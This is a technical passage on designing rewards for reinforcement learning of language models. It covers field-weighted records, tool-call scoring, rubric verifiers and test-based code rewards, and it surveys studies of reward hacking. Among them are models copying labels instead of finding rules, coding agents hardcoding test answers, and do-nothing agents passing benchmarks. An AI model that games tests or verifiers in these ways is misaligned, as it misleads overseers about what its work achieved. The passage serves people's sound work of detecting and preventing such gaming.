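When brevity was added to the score with equal weight, both models ended up writing only a guess of about nine tokens. The smaller weight of 0.1 prevented collapse in only one of the four cases. On a hard problem, a group may contain no correct output, so its rewards are all 0 or 0.1. GRPO rescales that difference to full size, as it does with any small credit.

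Taking the minimum of the scores usefully gives no reward for a short wrong answer, but it also gives none for a long correct one. A bare guess is occasionally right, and guessing raised the smaller model's rate of short, correct answers from 0.6% to 12.5%. Training settled there, although the gated model reached 16.4%.

Li and colleagues also prove a result about a simplified model with two all-or-nothing rewards. One strategy always earns the easy reward. The other pursues the hard one and succeeds with probability $\rho$, apart from a chance $\eta$ that either strategy earns both. For any rule $f$ that treats the two rewards alike, the easy strategy's average exceeds the hard one's by

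$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\bigl(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $f$ the average of the two rewards, the easy strategy's expected reward is 0.045 higher than the hard one's, even though the hard one works nine times in ten. If $f$ gives a higher score for one success than for none, idealized GRPO training converges on the easy strategy from any starting point.

Their gate multiplies the correctness reward by a factor that depends on the second reward. When the second reward is for brevity, a wrong answer earns 0, a long right answer 0.5 and a short right answer 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate shortened answers by 33% and 44% but lowered the share of problems solved by three to five percentage points. The second rewards were artificial and chosen because they were easy to earn, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to records, but the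 mechanism behind it needs only one field that is much easier than the rest.

A gate helps only if some outputs pass it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training, credits a correctness gate with ending reward hacking in a model whose main reward was F1. It also warns that if the main reward is near zero on almost every output, the gate blocks everything and the model can't learn. Multiplying by a fractional main score is gentler than setting a threshold for it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that the two methods are equivalent for all-or-nothing rewards. With continuous rewards, thresholds made training unstable and responses too short, while multiplication preserved performance.

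Another proposal is to change the training method instead of the reward. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that once the rewards are summed, GRPO's advantages depend only on the totals, not on which part earned them. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up, and reports that this prevented a collapse on a mathematics task. Separate normalization makes the advantages reflect which part an output got right, but it still rewards outputs that get only the easy part right. When Li and colleagues tested a similar method with the brevity reward, it solved only 15.1% and 21.7% of the problems.

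### Missing and invented values

In a field that is usually empty, a model can err by missing a value or inventing one. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* advises deciding which error is worse before writing the reward.

When a value is rare, accuracy barely distinguishes a model that detects it from one that always gives the common answer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 releases report a lost aircraft. A model finds all 100 losses but also invents one in 1% of the other releases, which adds 99 false losses. Nearly half of the losses it reports are therefore false, but its accuracy on this field is 99.01%, compared with 99% for always answering that no aircraft was lost.

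Giving no points for a correct zero is not a good way to stop rewarding empty fields. If the designer also deducts a point for each invented loss, every output on a release without a loss earns exactly one point less than under exact match, so the advantages stay the same. If the designer deducts nothing, an invented loss scores the same as a correct zero, and the reward no longer discourages inventing losses.

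The model's best answer depends on the size of the deduction for an invented loss relative to the credit for a real one. This ratio sets a confidence threshold for reporting a loss, as it does for list items. The threshold remains if the designer adds the field's score to the others, but multiplying the scores removes it, because a missed loss and an invented one both reduce the whole record's score to zero.

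### Rewards for format

Many rewards also pay for form. In December 2025, Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-STRUCT*, described a layered reward for JSON output, with five parts that they weight and add up:

- Structure: 1 if all the required keys are present.
- Format: 0.5 for a Markdown code block and 0.3 for the label "json".
- Validity: 1 if the output parses as JSON.
- Correctness: the F1 score of the content against the gold answer.
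- Length: a deduction of 0.1 if the output is too short or too long.

With equal weights, a well-formed record with every field blank earns 2.8 of the 3.8 available points. Hu and Wu, who trained Qwen3-4B to write recipes as JSON, gave validity and structure higher weights, which would raise that share.

| Method | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% |
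| Constrained decoding | 100.0% | 99.8% | 79.5% |
| Layered reward | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Layered reward without validity | 68.3% | 85.2% | not reported |
| Layered reward without structure | 90.5% | 45.6% | not reported |
| Layered reward without format | 88.2% | 87.1% | not reported |

The model learned valid syntax in roughly the first 100 steps and then improved the content, rather than drifting towards blank records. Hu and Wu attribute this order to the heavy weights on form. They cite potential-based shaping in support, but its theorem doesn't cover their reward, because a finished output keeps its credit for form. They also didn't test a version in which form was a gate, so the results don't show that rewarding form was necessary.

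In the row without validity, more outputs passed the structure check than parsed as JSON, so the check must accept some invalid JSON. Under the published formula, a key counts as present if its name appears anywhere in the output, even in a sentence.

Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, makes a format reward pointless because every output would earn it, but it took up to six times as long in this experiment. Without constrained decoding, a parsing gate is the safer choice if the untrained model often produces valid JSON. If the model rarely does, a small format reward can help at first. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for the right final answer, and rewards matching the reference's intermediate steps only if the final answer is right. A well-formatted output with a wrong answer therefore earns 0.10 no matter how many steps match,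 while one with the right answer and all steps matching can earn about 1.21.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a small record whose fields depend on each other. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score three things: the Jaccard overlap between the sets of tool names, the Jaccard overlap between the parameter names of each matched pair of calls, and the number of parameter values that match exactly. They pair the calls to maximize the total $M$, and then compute

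$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\,\frac{M}{S_{\max}} - 3,$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total. The result runs from −3 to 3, and correct format adds 1. *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (2026) still uses essentially the same formulas.

Suppose a user asks for incidents in Kandahar in 2011. The gold answer is one call to a search tool with two parameters, so $S_{\max}$ is $1 + 1 + 2 = 4$. The published formulas give these scores.

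| Output | Tool names | Parameter names | Values | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Right tool, wrong year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Deletion tool, right parameters | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 34 searches, one for each province | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Deleting the incidents scores the same as searching the wrong year. Searching every province gets full marks, because the formula compares sets of tool names and ignores unmatched calls to the same tool. Qian and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their trained models averaged between 0.9 and 1.6 calls on a set of search questions. Designers can fix both problems by giving credit for parameters only when the tool is right, and by dividing by the number of calls made or the number expected, whichever is larger, as with lists. *MATCH* (2026) also uses hierarchical gates for tool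 calls.

The experiments support partial credit here. Qian and colleagues compared their reward with stricter versions on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The table shows the results for their reward and the strictest version. "Irrelevance" is the share of cases in which the model correctly declined to call an unsuitable tool.

| Model | Overall, partial credit | Overall, all-or-nothing | Irrelevance, partial credit | Irrelevance, all-or-nothing |
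|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% | 56.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 51.4% | 84.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 36.0% | 62.2% | 61.9% |

The reason for the gain seems to vary by model. The smallest model wrote basic calls with similar accuracy under either reward (78.0% against 76.4%), but the all-or-nothing reward made it call tools when none was suitable. Llama became much worse at writing the calls themselves under that reward.

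The relative weight of format and correctness also affected accuracy. When Qian and colleagues narrowed the range of the correctness reward to between −1 and 1, overall accuracy fell to 39.5% for the smallest model and dropped by less than two points for the others. Shifting weight gradually from format to correctness did slightly better than fixed weights on the two larger models, while an abrupt switch did worse on all three. A reward for longer reasoning reduced the smallest model's accuracy to 33.2%.

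### Records within records

Suppose each incident record also contains a list of detainees, each with a name, nationality, age and role. The designer can pair the model's detainees with the gold ones, score each pair as a small record, and divide the total by the length of the longer list. Detainees should be paired only if they meet some condition, such as having matching names. Otherwise an invented detainee with the nationality "Afghan" and a blank age would earn half credit against many real ones.

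Nesting also gives fields implicit weights, which depend on how the scores are averaged. For example, a release with a date, a province and ten detainees with four details each contains 42 values. If every value counts equally, the date carries about 2% of the reward. If scores are averaged level by level, so that the date, the province and the list of detainees count equally, the date carries a third and each detail about a detainee less than 1%. Averaging level by level is easier to control because the date's weight doesn't shrink as the number of detainees grows.

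Tree edit distance avoids pairing rules by treating the whole record as a tree, with a node for each key and each value. It counts the node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. Dividing this count by the size of the larger tree and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score.

This measure gives a lot of credit for correct structure. The five-field record has 11 nodes: a root, five keys and five values. A record with the right keys and no values needs five insertions, so it scores 0.55. The constant record for the Kandahar raid needs one change and scores 0.91, more than it does under the equal sum. Key order also affects the usual algorithms, although it has no meaning in JSON, so the designer should sort the keys first.

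The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related reward that compares the syntax trees of programs. For records, tree edit distance seems more useful as a diagnostic than as a reward, because a designer can usually name the fields that matter.

### Shopify's valid but wrong filters

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes gates in a commercial product. Shopify trained a model for its assistant, Sidekick, with GRPO. The reward first checked whether an output had valid syntax and followed the schema, the list of permitted fields and values. Language models then judged whether the output did what the merchant wanted.

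One request was to select customers whose status was "enabled". The correct filter checks that the account status field is "ENABLED", but the model learned to look for customers with the tag "enabled" instead. Tags are a real field that accepts any text, so this filter is valid and passes a syntax gate. Comparing it with a gold filter would have caught the error, because the value was in the wrong field.

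The model also invented identifiers and used values that the schema doesn't permit, which a complete schema check should catch. A gate can also encourage the refusals described earlier, although Shopify doesn't give the size of the rewards. If a failed attempt earns nothing and a judge gives a polite refusal even a little credit, refusing is the better choice for any task the model usually fails.

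Shopify revised both the validators and the judges. The syntax checks went from about 93% accurate to 99%, and the average correlation of the judges, which Shopify calibrates against human ratings, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The quality of whole conversations had been lower than that of a model fine-tuned on examples, and after these changes it was equal. By this measure, reinforcement learning brought no gain over the simpler method of fine-tuning.

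### Rubrics as records

For open-ended answers, designers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. The reward is usually the weighted sum of these marks, so each criterion acts like a field.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such a reward can fail. The verifier may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

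To measure verifier failure, they took the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Designers can reduce the risk of accepting such answers by splitting these criteria, though each part then earns credit on its own. Both verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

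Stronger verification also reduced the loss of overall quality from training. When judges rated answers on a seven-point scale without the rubric, the loss shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even with the strong verifier, after medical training, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, while judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise.

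Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' contents are responsible. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. With training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

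*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that summing the criteria causes the problem. Training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria for medical questions raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then kept the same criteria and changed other parts of the reward.

| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
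|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Sum with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 |
| One judgment of the whole list | 36.7 |

When scores were summed, a model could skip the one piece of advice that mattered and make up the points with easy extras. Changing the unit of scoring recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less, and the researchers also had to rewrite them.

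*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each group of outputs on a random subset of the criteria, so that fixed templates earn reward less reliably. But a model can still earn credit from easy criteria alone. When Li and colleagues tried this method with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the model exploited the last two and its correctness fell severely.

The full method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rewrites each group of criteria as one requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that requirement. The model trained with this method scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model. The reward still adds up the group scores, so extra material still raises the reward, and the answers grew to about three times their original length.

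## Giving partial credit for code

Because a program has no fields to compare with a gold answer, the verifier runs it on a set of inputs, called tests, and compares each result with the expected one. The simplest partial credit is the fraction of tests passed. Like the equal sum over fields, this gives every test the same weight, so a program can get most of the credit by passing the easy ones.

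### What the fraction of tests measures

If a program passes $k$ of $K$ tests, the reward is $k/K$. This is a sensible measure of progress only if each test checks something different and if programs that pass more tests are closer to being right.

Tests often overlap. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that many tests in CodeContests+, a training set with about 100 tests per problem, closely resemble each other. If 90 of 100 tests are ordinary inputs and ten cover the difficult cases, a program that passes only the ordinary ones still earns 0.9.

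A program can also earn substantial partial credit by guessing. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and half the tests expect "yes", a program that always prints "yes" earns 0.5. *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation* (Forišek, 2006) gives a less obvious example, in which a program must find the fewest colours needed to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. Four colours are always enough, and it is easy to check whether one or two will do. A program that checks this and otherwise flips a coin between 3 and 4 can expect to pass at least half the tests, whichever tests the examiner chooses.

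The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students, gave points for each test separately when Forišek studied it. He found simple but incorrect methods that scored well on its tests from 2004 and 2005.

| Task | Wrong method | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis | Search until time runs out, then print the best answer so far | 80 |
| Farmer | Take the largest pieces first, and flip a coin in some cases | 90 or more |
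| Hermes | Take the shorter step each time, with one exception | 45 |
| Rectangle | Make two piles equal whenever possible | 70 |

On the Artemis task, several contestants submitted correct programs that were too slow for the larger tests and got about 40 points, half the score of the wrong method. On the Farmer task, no choice of tests could have brought the wrong method's expected score below 50.

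### How the Olympiad groups its tests

IOI's *Competition rules* (2010) divided each task into subtasks of increasing difficulty. A program earned the points for a fixed-score subtask only if it passed all of that subtask's tests. According to Forišek, the Polish national contest already grouped tests this way, and so did several tasks at the 2005 Olympiad.

IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025) state the rule more generally: a subtask's score is the lowest score on any of its tests. If $s_t$ is the score on test $t$, from 0 to 1, and group $g$ has weight $w_g$, the reward is

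$$R = \sum_g w_g \min_{t \in g} s_t.$$

Suppose a program must read a list of incident dates and print "yes" if any date occurs twice. The designer writes ten tests in three groups.

| Group | Tests expecting "yes" | Tests expecting "no" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists in date order | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Short lists in any order | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Very long lists in any order | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |

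In the unordered lists, the repeated dates are never next to each other. In one "yes" test from each group, the repeated date comes last. Five programs then score as follows.

| Program | Tests passed | Fraction | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints "yes" | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compares only neighbouring dates | 7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Compares every pair, too slow for long lists | 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fast, but skips the last date by mistake | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
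| Fast and correct | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The fraction of tests passed gives three very different programs the same reward. Grouping the tests gives the highest reward to the slow program, which is right whenever it finishes, and nothing to the program that always prints "yes". It also gives nothing to the program with one small mistake, even though a programmer could fix it in seconds. Forišek notes this drawback of the Polish system.

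Each group must contain tests for both answers. If the third group expected only "no", a program that always printed "no" would earn 0.3.

A program can also pass a small group of tests by luck. One that flips a coin on every test passes a group of $n$ tests with probability $2^{-n}$. In the example, its expected reward falls from 0.5 when the reward is the fraction of tests passed to 0.1 under grouping, but it still has a 28% chance of passing at least one group. If GRPO sampled 16 such outputs for a prompt, at least one would almost certainly pass a group, and training would reinforce it. With ten tests in a group, the chance of passing that group falls to 1 in 1,024.

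The Olympiad also takes a contestant's best score on each subtask across all submissions, so two programs that each solve half a task can add up to full marks. Someone who asks a model for a program usually gets only one program, so a reward should score each program separately.

### From types of failure to fractions

Early partial credit for code depended on how a program failed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave −1 to a program that didn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that failed any test and +1 to one that passed them all. A program that failed one test earned the same as one that failed every test.

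They then subtracted from each program's reward the reward of the program the model wrote when it always chose the most likely next word. If that program crashed, another program that ran but gave wrong answers scored $-0.3 - (-0.6) = +0.3$, so training reinforced the incorrect program.

Later projects used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and Xiaomi's MiMo gave harder tests more weight. Others, such as DeepCoder, returned to all-or-nothing rewards because models might game partial credit.

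In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards, holding everything else constant. They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 403 new problems. They also tried RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

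| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, fraction | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The fractional reward made no real difference to single-attempt results, except on Qwen3-4B, where it did worse. Over 16 attempts, it was behind by about two points in every comparison. It sped up early training under GRPO, but much less under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO enlarges partial credit while fully correct programs are scarce.

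The problem was the direction of the signal, not a shortage of it. Among groups that gave any signal, 47.2% of programs earned a reward between 0 and 1. But a program that takes a shortcut can pass many tests, while one that needs only a minor correction can fail most of them. Programs with partial scores also pushed the model in different directions, and these updates tended to cancel out.

Giving harder tests more weight didn't help. Neither did training on the fraction for the first third of the run and then switching to all-or-nothing; those runs ended at 40.6% and 57.8%. The same kind of warm-up was decisive for Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles, but their model couldn't solve any of those puzzles at the start. Here, under each reward, the first model solved about 77% of its training problems at least once.

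Zhang and colleagues report a small advantage for partial credit when the tests contain mistakes. They trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of the fraction passed otherwise. Each problem had about 200 tests, many written by a language model, and some tests still rejected correct programs after several rounds of checking. If 1% of tests had such errors, independently, a set of 200 would be free of them only 13% of the time.

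Under their reward, a correct program that fails one faulty test earns 0.0995. GRPO enlarges that small credit when no program in the group passes every test, which happens when a faulty test rejects every correct program.

| Tests and reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, all-or-nothing | 65.41 | 35.56 |
| New tests, all-or-nothing | 67.84 | 38.47 |
| New tests, small partial credit | 68.39 | 38.50 |

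Better tests raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.43 points, and partial credit added 0.55. The researchers built the better tests by collecting nearly correct programs, writing tests that at least one of them failed, and grouping the tests by which programs failed them. They then chose some tests from each group, which removes much of the overlap that makes the fraction of tests passed misleading.

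### What weak tests did to small models

All-or-nothing rewards give no credit for passing half the tests, but a wrong program still earns full reward if the tests miss its mistake. The program earns that reward every time the model writes it, so the error in the reward doesn't average out as random noise does.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the problems, with an all-or-nothing reward based on either the original tests or the added ones. Both versions used the same problems, settings, amount of computing and five random seeds, and ran for 400 steps per seed. Zhang then used the added tests to score both versions on 292 other problems.

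Zhang preregistered the method and success criterion for the main comparison before seeing any results. The criterion was that the original tests should lower performance on the other problems by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Models trained on the added tests passed easily, finishing 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both versions improved on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by about 1.6 on a second benchmark.

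During training, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the added tests. Roughly 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the added tests, and this share hardly changed during the run.

Zhang calls all these programs false positives, but some were correct programs that a faulty added test rejected. An audit checked all 2,821 against written rules approved by a person and found real bugs in 1,342, or 47.57%. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs came from a limited number of problems. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions and time limits. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these other reasons, so a designer who trusts a larger test set without checking it may overestimate how many bugs it has caught.

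### Why the wrong programs did little harm

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the model already made instead of teaching it new ones. The untrained models wrote the same wrong answers, and on 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent errors, those answers made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' accepted programs as of the trained models'. The models also didn't converge on one trick. On the problem with the most wrong programs, all 55 with confirmed bugs were different.

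The way GRPO computes advantages fits this account. When a group contains both a correct program and an accepted wrong one, both get the same advantage, so training doesn't favour either. Training most clearly favours wrong programs in groups where every accepted program fails the added tests. These made up 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, and the share didn't grow.

Two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results. Audits found real bugs in 45.37% and 62.78% of their disputed programs, though the Llama figure is less reliable because that audit was less thorough. Zhang also trained both models for 800 steps and saw no growth in the rewarded errors. However, the Llama test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

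In the experiment, which used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, the weak tests distorted the reward far more than they harmed the model. That doesn't justify training a large model on three tests per problem, because a more capable model may produce errors that a small one never does, and longer programs leave more room for them. The experiment also couldn't reliably detect a loss between 0.2 and 1.5 points, and it didn't examine rewards for the fraction of tests passed.

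One practical result seems useful beyond this scale. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the added ones. This share predicted which problems would produce wrong rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 problems flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests of 18 problems would have removed about half of the wrong rewards.

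Weak tests can also waste a run by accepting nearly everything. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection. Rewards quickly approached 1, so most groups gave almost no signal, and the average score on three benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests brought the average to 57.7, and strengthening the tests for the remaining problems brought it to 58.8.

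### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A different weakness did teach a model to cheat, within a similar number of steps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must write a logical rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

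The usual verifier runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and checks the labels, so it also accepts "train0 is eastbound", which only copies a label from the prompt. Some models wrote the copied labels as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1", which applies only to those particular cars.

Helff and colleagues expose this by renaming the objects after the model has answered. Train0 becomes t1, its car becomes c1, and so on, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but "Train0 is eastbound" fails because no object is called train0 any more. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it is a shortcut.

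The table gives results for the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column adds the shortcuts back in to show the score the usual verifier would have given.

| Model | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
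| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

Without renaming, GPT-5 nano would have come first, although it found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and more common on harder ones. GPT-5 mini also used them more often at higher reasoning effort.

All the models that took shortcuts had probably been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and none of the models without that training took any. This comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume that they were trained this way. Two OLMo models that did have this training took no shortcuts.

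Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual verifier and the other by the renaming check. With the usual verifier, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, answers earned about 3.5 points more, out of a maximum of 10, than they would have after renaming. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run of each kind on one family of puzzles.

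The difference from the MBPP experiment probably comes more from the exploit than from the length of training. On MBPP, each gap in the tests let through particular mistakes on one problem, so learning one wrong program wouldn't help with the next. Copying labels works on every puzzle and needs only information from the prompt. A reward can therefore work despite many scattered errors but fail because of one trick that works on every problem. Model size may also matter, and neither experiment separates its effect from that of the exploit.

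### Hardcoded tests

In programming, the closest equivalent of copying labels is hardcoding, where the program recognizes an input it has seen and returns a stored result instead of calculating the answer. If the prompt shows three of the ten tests that determine the reward, and the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a hardcoded program earns 0.3 without solving anything. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it earns nothing unless the model can see every test.

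Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained most of the tests. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Hardcoding was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex with GPT-5 did it on 0.7% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. These were finished products from 2025, so the figures don't indicate how often a model would hardcode during training.

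The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a valid answer, but the test accepted only 20250126 and 1. On these nine, Codex hardcoded four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. A model can hardly pass such a test without hardcoding the answer, so using the test in a reward would teach the model to hardcode.

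The hidden tests caught some of the cheating but missed a subtler kind. Claude Code often solved small inputs properly and guessed a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Three of its improper solutions passed the hidden tests as well, because those tests came from the same unbalanced set as the visible ones. Hidden tests also wrongly flagged some honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code detected clear cases of cheating better than hidden tests did.

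The International Olympiad in Informatics forbids this kind of cheating, in which contestants work out the test data and fit a program to it. A program breaks the rule if it would solve significantly fewer tests after the organizers replaced the data with an equivalent set, such as one made with a different random seed. Renaming the trains applies the same idea to logic puzzles.

### Rules for tests, and their costs

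The prompt can show examples, but none of them should count towards the reward. The designer therefore needs more tests, and the model may fail on requirements the prompt never stated. Before training, the designer should run several independently written correct programs on the hidden tests and repair or remove any test that rejects one. If the model can open files, the tests must also be stored where it can't read or edit them.

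When full successes are too rare for an all-or-nothing reward, grouped tests give better partial credit than the fraction of tests passed, though none of the experiments above trained a model on them. Each group should cover one simpler version of the problem, include every common answer, and mix ordinary inputs with awkward ones. Someone has to design these groups for each problem, and a program with a small bug can lose the credit for several groups.

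Grouping tests limits the damage from faulty ones. Suppose each of 100 tests has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct programs. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program earns full credit 37% of the time. If the tests form ten equal groups, it earns 90% of the credit on average. If a faulty test rejects every program in a GRPO group, each program loses the same amount of credit. That loss cancels out, so the other groups of tests still provide a signal.

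The test inputs should vary, ideally with new ones generated during training, so that programs can't pass by storing answers. Programs written for the same prompt should be tested on the same inputs, because otherwise some would score higher by getting easier ones. Generating inputs this way requires code that produces them, code that rejects invalid ones and a trusted solution that supplies the expected results. Any mistake in that solution carries over into the reward. Ye and colleagues automated most of this work with language models, and their checks discarded 30% to 50% of the generated tests.

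Running more tests also takes more computing. Ye and colleagues reduced about 100 tests per problem to about 20 by keeping those that caught wrong programs written by models of different sizes, along with the longest and shortest inputs. With their best test generator, the share of wrong programs caught fell only from 95.6% to 94.7%. But those wrong programs came from existing models, so the smaller set may miss errors that appear only during training. Fuzzing, which runs the verifier on many automatically varied programs, can find some of these errors in advance.

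Varied inputs are easy to generate for the task with repeated dates. A few lines of code can draw random dates, repeat one of them in half the lists and shuffle the result, and the trusted solution is just as short.

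## Testing the reward before and during training

A designer can test grading code before any model trains on it. Each test compares the reward with a better judgment of quality, which may come from a person, a stricter verifier, or an output the designer made wrong on purpose.

### Scoring outputs that ignore the task

The easiest test is to score the degenerate policies described earlier on several hundred real prompts. The designer should also try a blank string and a record with the whole prompt pasted into each text field. If any of these scores close to the untrained model's ordinary outputs, the reward can be gamed.

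This test has exposed flaws in published benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent (a model that acts through tools) handles requests from airline and shop customers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The do-nothing agent passed tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because an agent passes these if the database stays unchanged. An agent that printed the entire database passed 40%, because it also passed a few tasks that only required the reply to contain certain text.

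GRPO compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt, so comparing a trick's average reward with the model's across all prompts isn't enough. Suppose a blank record earns 0.25 on every prompt and the untrained model averages 0.60 overall. If the model averages only 0.10 on a fifth of the prompts, a blank record would get a positive advantage there. The designer should therefore count the prompts on which each trick earns more than the model's average reward for that prompt.

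Gates need the same test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarize and then stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission invalid, but the scoring code gave it a perfect score.

### Searching for wrong outputs that score well

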